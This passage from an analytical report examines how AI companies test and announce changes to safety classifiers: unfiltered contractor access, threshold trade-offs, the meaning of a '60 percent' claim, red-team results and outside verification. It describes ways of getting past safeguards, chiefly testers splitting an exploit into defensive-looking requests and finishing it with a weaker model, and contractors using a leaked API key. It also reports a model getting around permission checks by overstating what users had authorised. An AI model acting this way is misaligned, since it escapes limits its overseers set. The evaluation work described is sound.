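After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the workers had typed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

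That is only partly reassuring, because the search depended on one model's judgement and staff left about 350 of the red-teaming transcripts unread. Anthropic says an attacker would have been hardest to spot among the red-teamers, because their job was to ask for dangerous things.

The company's February report had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering these platforms. The company now rates the risk in that period as low, and it added that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls such gaps the right thing to worry about and points out that these mistakes last a long time and spread widely. If somebody claimed to have beaten the classifiers, Zvi would now think there was a good chance they had bypassed them without a jailbreak.

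A second failure on the same platforms supports that view. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had used a flaw to get an API key. The key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, without the biology classifiers blocking anything. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The block counts should have revealed the first gap. If the classifiers had blocked even 0.05 percent of 133 million exchanges, they would have recorded about 66,500 blocks, but they recorded none. An automatic alarm for any busy route with no blocks would have exposed the fault within days. Companies can also test every route daily, including those for contractors and staff, by sending a harmless message that the classifier is built to catch. Some red-teamers need a model without filters, but the system should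 still log what the filters would have done, and each exemption should expire unless somebody renews it.

### Complaints and commercial pressure

A company has commercial reasons to give some feedback more weight. Customers whose requests are blocked may cancel that month, while most victims of a poisoner who used the model are not customers. Meta's researchers chose heart reactions as a feedback signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return the following week. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o because its trial users liked it.

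This can change which threshold a company chooses. In the worked example for the cost rule, a missed harmful request was counted as 10,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block, and the middle threshold, 0.7, did the least harm. But suppose most of the harm from a miss falls on strangers, so the company loses only 100 times as much from a miss as from a wrongful block. The company would then lose least with the loosest threshold, 0.9. That threshold would let through 20 harmful requests a day instead of five, and every customer complaint would seem to confirm the choice.

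Companies can also face pressure to tighten their safeguards. A public disaster could cost a company far more than lost subscriptions would, and after the government shut down Fable 5, Anthropic tightened its filter against a technique it considered minor.

Complaints have also helped correct real errors. Fable 5 was clearly wrong to block "hello", and many of the problems users reported with résumés and debugging were also real faults. The biology update followed weeks of ridicule, but Anthropic also took expert advice and retested the classifier before loosening it. Dismissing such complaints as commercial pressure would have left doctors and students with a worse tool without improving safety.

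Complaints are therefore good evidence that a particular request deserves an answer, but they are poor evidence of how strict the whole system should be. The nurse's report can justify a new allowed category or test. It doesn't justify loosening the threshold unless reviewers have also examined a random sample of traffic and what the looser setting would let through. People whose targets depend on customer retention should not approve that change.

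## Checking that a change worked

After changing a safeguard, a company has to check whether the change worked. Before release, staff test the new version on the cases the old one got wrong, measure missed harms and false alarms on fresh data, attack the new version, and run it alongside the old one without letting its decisions affect users. They then release it in stages, monitor each product separately, and stay ready to restore the previous version.

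Anthropic's cybersecurity update of September 1, 2026, illustrates most of these checks. It came with Claude Fable 5.1, after months of complaints from programmers. One founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic made its classifiers more precise and changed a rule so that Fable may now search source code for vulnerabilities, though it may not write exploits for them.

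### Checks before release

Rerunning old failures, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks, is quick and catches faults that have come back. But when a company changes its policy, the right answer to an old test may change too. After Amazon's June report, for example, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the researchers' method of finding vulnerabilities. If the researchers were searching source code, Fable 5.1 should now answer many of the same requests, and a test still labelled "block" will record a failure where there is none. Staff therefore have to relabel old tests whenever the policy changes. They should also keep the old labels so they can later tell improvements in the classifier from changes in the labels.

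Old tests don't cover new kinds of request, so the company also needs fresh samples of harmless and harmful ones. Anthropic used defensive coding sessions as the harmless sample, and forbidden requests and its tests of hacking ability as the harmful one. Without safeguards, Fable 5.1 wrote a complete exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on Firefox's JavaScript engine. When the safeguards were on, the classifiers consistently fired in every hacking test, and Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for cyberattacks than Opus 4.8. That conclusion only covers people who ask openly. Someone who disguises the task may get further, so testers also have to attack the new version and adapt when it blocks them.

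In a silent run, the new classifier scores live requests while the old one still makes the decisions, so the test doesn't affect users. Cunningham and colleagues ran their weapons classifier this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The 0.05 percent refusal rate they reported is the share of requests the new system would have refused. That rate includes both correct and wrongful refusals, and requests over the Christmas holidays may differ from those in an ordinary month.

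The most useful requests to review are those on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the old classifier blocks 1,000 requests out of a million, the new one would block 400, and 350 are on both lists. The update would then allow 650 requests that the old version blocked and block 50 that the old version allowed. Reviewers can read all 50 and a sample of the 650. If they looked only at the totals, they would see 600 fewer blocked requests and miss the 50 newly blocked ones.

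If the old classifier stops an answer halfway during a silent run, the new one can't be tested on the rest. The new classifier also doesn't block anything during the run, so the company doesn't learn whether users would respond to a block by rewording the request, complaining or leaving, or how attackers would adapt.

### Releasing in stages and going back

A company's own staff are often the first to use a new version. While Anthropic's staff were trying out a new model, monitoring caught it working around permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses, too rarely for a test of a few hundred prompts to find.

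A company can also try a new rule on a less dangerous model first. Anthropic allowed source-code searches on Claude Opus 5 in July, several weeks before it allowed them on Fable. Opus 5 is much worse at turning vulnerabilities into exploits, so a mistake in the rule would have done less damage. Anthropic doesn't describe this as a trial, but the earlier change gave the company some experience of the rule in real use.

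Another option is to start with new customers. On September 1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its reasoning. People had used such edits to copy the model's abilities. Existing accounts can still make them for now. Starting with new accounts spares customers whose software depends on the old behaviour, but Anthropic learns little from the first stage about how much the change will disrupt them.

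Once the update is out, staff need separate counts of wrongful blocks for each product. Suppose a chat app wrongly blocks 900 requests a day and a coding tool 100, and after an update the counts are 300 and 200. Wrongful blocks have halved overall but doubled in the coding tool. The same block can also do more harm in one product than in another, for example when an app has no fallback.

Finally, the company should decide in advance what would make it restore the old version and who can order a rollback at night or on a weekend. OpenAI needed about a day to return all users to the earlier GPT-4o. If an update loosened a safeguard, rolling it back brings back some wrongful blocks, so fairly weak evidence is enough to justify it. If the update fixed a jailbreak, a full rollback would make the jailbreak work again, so it is better to keep the part that blocks the reported technique and roll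 back only the rest. A rollback cannot recover an exploit that the model has already written for someone.

### What fell by 60 percent

Anthropic described the result of the September update in two ways on the same page. It wrote that its newest cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", and it told Claude Code users to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. An intervention is any block, mistaken or not.

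News outlets reported different figures. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* gave the drop in false positives, while Axios gave the drop in interventions. MacRumors (2026) combined the two and told Claude Code users to expect about 60 percent fewer false positives. In June, a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK had similarly taken Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions to mean a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

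The difference matters because several changes can produce the same fall in interventions. Suppose a coding tool's safeguards intervene 1,000 times in a certain number of sessions before an update and 400 times in the same number afterwards. These invented counts show three ways in which that could happen:

| Requests blocked | New rule only | Better classifier only | Higher threshold only |
|---|---|---|---|
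| Attacks | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 40 |
| Source-code searches | 600 → 0 | 200 → 200 | 200 → 80 |
| Ordinary coding | 300 → 300 | 700 → 100 | 700 → 280 |
| **Total** | **1,000 → 400** | **1,000 → 400** | **1,000 → 400** |

A customer who hears only that interventions fell by 60 percent can't tell whether the fall came from the new rule, the better classifier or the higher threshold. The new rule lets people who search source code get their answers, but programmers who are debugging get blocked as often as before. The better classifier cuts blocks on ordinary coding by 86 percent. The higher threshold reduces blocks for everyone, including attackers, who get 60 more requests through.

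Counting false positives instead helps only if the company explains which rules it used to judge the blocks. If staff judge each version by the rules in force at the time, the first column has 300 false positives both before and after the update. If they apply the new rule to the old blocks too, the 600 source-code searches also count as false positives, and the total falls by 67 percent, from 900 to 300, although the classifier is no more accurate.

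Anthropic attributes its 60 percent partly to the new rule, so it evidently counted at least some of the old blocks on vulnerability searches as false positives. It had some reason to, since in July it had described many of these searches as low-risk requests that it blocked only as a precaution. Blocks on defensive coding also fell, so accuracy improved too. The company hasn't published how much of the 60 percent came from the new rule and how much from better accuracy.

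If interventions and false positives both fell by 60 percent in the same traffic, then correct blocks must also have fallen by 60 percent, unless they were too rare to affect the total. They were probably too rare, since few programmers are attackers. In that case the two figures measure nearly the same thing, and neither shows much about how well the safeguards catch attacks.

The baseline is also uncertain, because Anthropic compares the update with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which had changed since launch. The classifier it added in July, after the Amazon report, made wrongful blocks more common. Suppose there were 1,000 wrongful blocks per day at launch, 1,500 after the July change and 600 after the September update. The update would then have reduced them by 60 percent from the July level, but the total would be only 40 percent lower than at launch. According to Anthropic's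 system card, Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, so the update did more than undo the July increase, but it is unclear how much more.

The description of the 85 percent figure for biology changed in a similar way. In August, Anthropic reported that the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. In September, it wrote that the safeguards fired 85 percent less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the update, 800 on elementary and medical questions and 200 on professional research. If fallbacks on the elementary and medical questions fell by 85 percent and those on research stayed the same, 320 would remain, a fall of 68 percent. For the total to fall by 85 percent, only 150 could remain, so at least 50 research requests that the company still means to block would now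 get through. Both statements can be true only if research requests made up very few of the original fallbacks, or if blocks on them fell too.

### Attacking the new safeguards

Reducing blocks is an improvement only if it doesn't also help attackers. Anthropic tested this with an automated attacker, a language model without safety training that plays the role of a human red-teamer. Each task runs in a sealed environment and has a goal that a program can check, such as encrypting a victim's files and sending a signal to the attacker's server. Other tasks involve stealing data, exploiting known vulnerabilities or getting a program to copy itself. The attacker can call Fable up to 400 times per task. It is notified when a safeguard blocks it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

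Fable 5.1 withstood this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did, which is good news for an update that loosened a rule. In June, SC Media reported that the attacker succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic had cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and unrepresentative. Those figures are hard to compare with the new results because Anthropic has since removed two tasks, added seven and switched to a newer model to detect cheating. It ran the revised test on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and two other models, so those four results can be compared with one another.

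The test also covers only the attacks that one automated attacker tries. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers partly on attacks from automated red-teamers, and it doesn't say how similar those red-teamers are to the attacker in the test. If they use similar methods, the classifiers have already been trained on attacks like the ones in the test. In one respect the test is harder on the classifiers than real use, because a real attacker who triggers hundreds of blocks risks losing their account.

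Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was permitted work, because the model had found and patched a vulnerability.

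In the other ten sessions, the testers had divided the attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as a request for a fix and a test of it, or for an explanation of a type of vulnerability. They never showed Fable the target or the overall aim in these sessions, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one with the help of a weaker model. For the Log4Shell vulnerability, for example, Fable wrote several components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, and the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target.

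This is the most informative of the robustness results because it exposes a weakness that block rates can't measure. Every request that Fable answered was one it was supposed to answer. The more defensive work a company allows, the more pieces an attacker can collect this way. Anthropic plays down the finding because it expects weaker models to produce comparable results unaided. That may well be true of vulnerabilities as famous as Log4Shell, but Anthropic could test it by giving the same testers the same tasks and the same number of hours with the weaker model alone.

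Seventy-four hours is also a short time to look for a universal jailbreak. A skilled team that finds one every 25 hours on average could still find none in 74 hours. When Cunningham and colleagues tested an earlier classifier for weapons questions, one tester found a universal jailbreak after about 100 hours.

Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts. It got nothing that could be used as a weapon and reported that refusals were "consistently restrictive in cyber tasks". A safeguard that blocked everything related to cybersecurity would have produced the same result, so the result is useful only when read together with the measurements of defensive coding.

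Gray Swan, a security company, used its own automated attacker in two tests. The first used 24 code files, each with a known vulnerability. The attacker got Fable to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which the new policy permits, but never to write a working exploit. The second used 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and the attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use ones.

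The results for harmful and dual-use questions are better considered separately than combined into a single failure rate of 1 percent. The attacker succeeded on none of the 100 harmful questions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and on two of the 100 dual-use questions, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.2 to 7 percent. These ranges apply only to similar questions and to this attacker, and a person with a new idea might do much better.

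ITPro links to a report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, the first time it had left the institute out. The institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so its absence makes it less reassuring that testers found none in September.

OpenAI has published some of the same kinds of evidence. For GPT-5.6, it improved its safeguards' coverage of universal jailbreaks that intensive automated red-teaming had found, and it tested GPT-6 Astra with its newest automated attackers. SecureBio, an outside organisation, measured both kinds of error Astra makes in biology with the safeguards on, which Anthropic's September evidence lacks. But neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a count of wrongful blocks in real traffic before and after a safeguard update. Google doesn't appear to have published attack results for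 a safeguard update either.

### What outsiders can verify

Customers can retry their own blocked requests after an update, but they can't check a claim about all users' traffic. Researchers often have to work from the companies' documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Simula, a research institute in Norway, compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they were. It did not test the models.

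Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that in the first half of 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it had banned 1.45 million accounts. About one banned account in 28 appealed in both periods, but the ratio of overturned bans to appeals rose from about 3 to 11 percent. This could be because Anthropic banned more people by mistake, its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes, or one faulty rule caught thousands of accounts.

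None of these numbers measures blocked requests. A nurse whose question about an overdose goes to a weaker model has nothing to appeal, because the nurse still has an account. Anthropic also reports on moderation, enforcement and complaints under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but only for certain features of its Claude.ai chat service, so a programmer's blocked request in Claude Code would not appear there.

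Other laws deal with harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require them to do so within 72 hours. California's definition includes deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or from a loss of control over a model. Wrongful refusals don't count, even if a safeguard refuses everyone in a profession. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone has used it generally wouldn't count either. Regulators may therefore learn about critical incidents but not about how often safeguards wrongly refuse requests or fail to block harmful ones in ordinary use.

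Independent testers could fill part of this gap if they could report what they find more easily. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Most had a field for the model's name but not for its version or the product in which the flaw appeared, although developers need these details to repair the flaw.

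Researchers built a form with six required fields that produces one standard report, which a tester can send to several developers and incident databases at once. Sharing reports this way would also help with checking fixes. When only the developer has the report, nobody else can test whether its fix worked. If a coordinating body has a copy, it can try the same prompts after the developer announces the fix, and can test whether other developers' models have the same flaw.

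Testers also need legal protection, because breaking a safeguard on purpose usually violates the company's terms, and they can lose their accounts for it. In 2025, Longpre and others proposed that developers accept reports of many kinds of flaw and promise not to take action against people who test in good faith. Criminals could also claim to be researchers, so the promise should apply only to testers who report promptly and don't spread dangerous details. Saving an illegal sexual image of a child as evidence may be a crime whatever the developer promises, and only one of the 12 reporting systems gave any guidance on this.

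Checking some claims requires access to the company's records. ITPro reports that the consulting firm Accenture will place AI specialists inside Anthropic to monitor how it develops its models. If evaluators in that position could draw their own random sample of blocked requests, they could directly test a figure such as the 60 percent.

### Figures to publish together

A company that announces fewer wrongful blocks could make the claim much easier to judge by publishing five things with it:

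| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Blocks per 1,000 requests and per session, for each product and subject | Whether some users are worse off despite a better average |
| Share of a random sample of blocks that reviewers consider wrongful, under both the old and the new rules | How much of the change comes from policy and how much from accuracy |
| Share of the same harmful requests that each version catches | Whether the company has simply raised the threshold |
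| Results of attacks on both versions, with equal time and the same tasks | Whether the new version is easier to get past |
| Exact versions and dates compared | Whether the update improves on the launch or only undoes a later tightening |

The company should also give the number of cases behind each rate, since a rate based on 100 prompts can be several percentage points off.

Publishing the catch rate for each type of attack would show criminals which attacks are most likely to succeed. The company could instead publish the overall rate and give the breakdown to independent evaluators, who would check whether any category had become much worse. Figures on wrongful blocks are less risky to publish if they are grouped into broad subjects, such as "clinical medicine" or "debugging".

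For the September update, Anthropic published block rates on defensive coding, catch rates on harmful requests and the results of several attacks. The main omission is a breakdown, by request type, of blocks in live traffic before and after the update. With that, a programmer could work out whether the 60 percent applies to debugging or mostly to searching for vulnerabilities.
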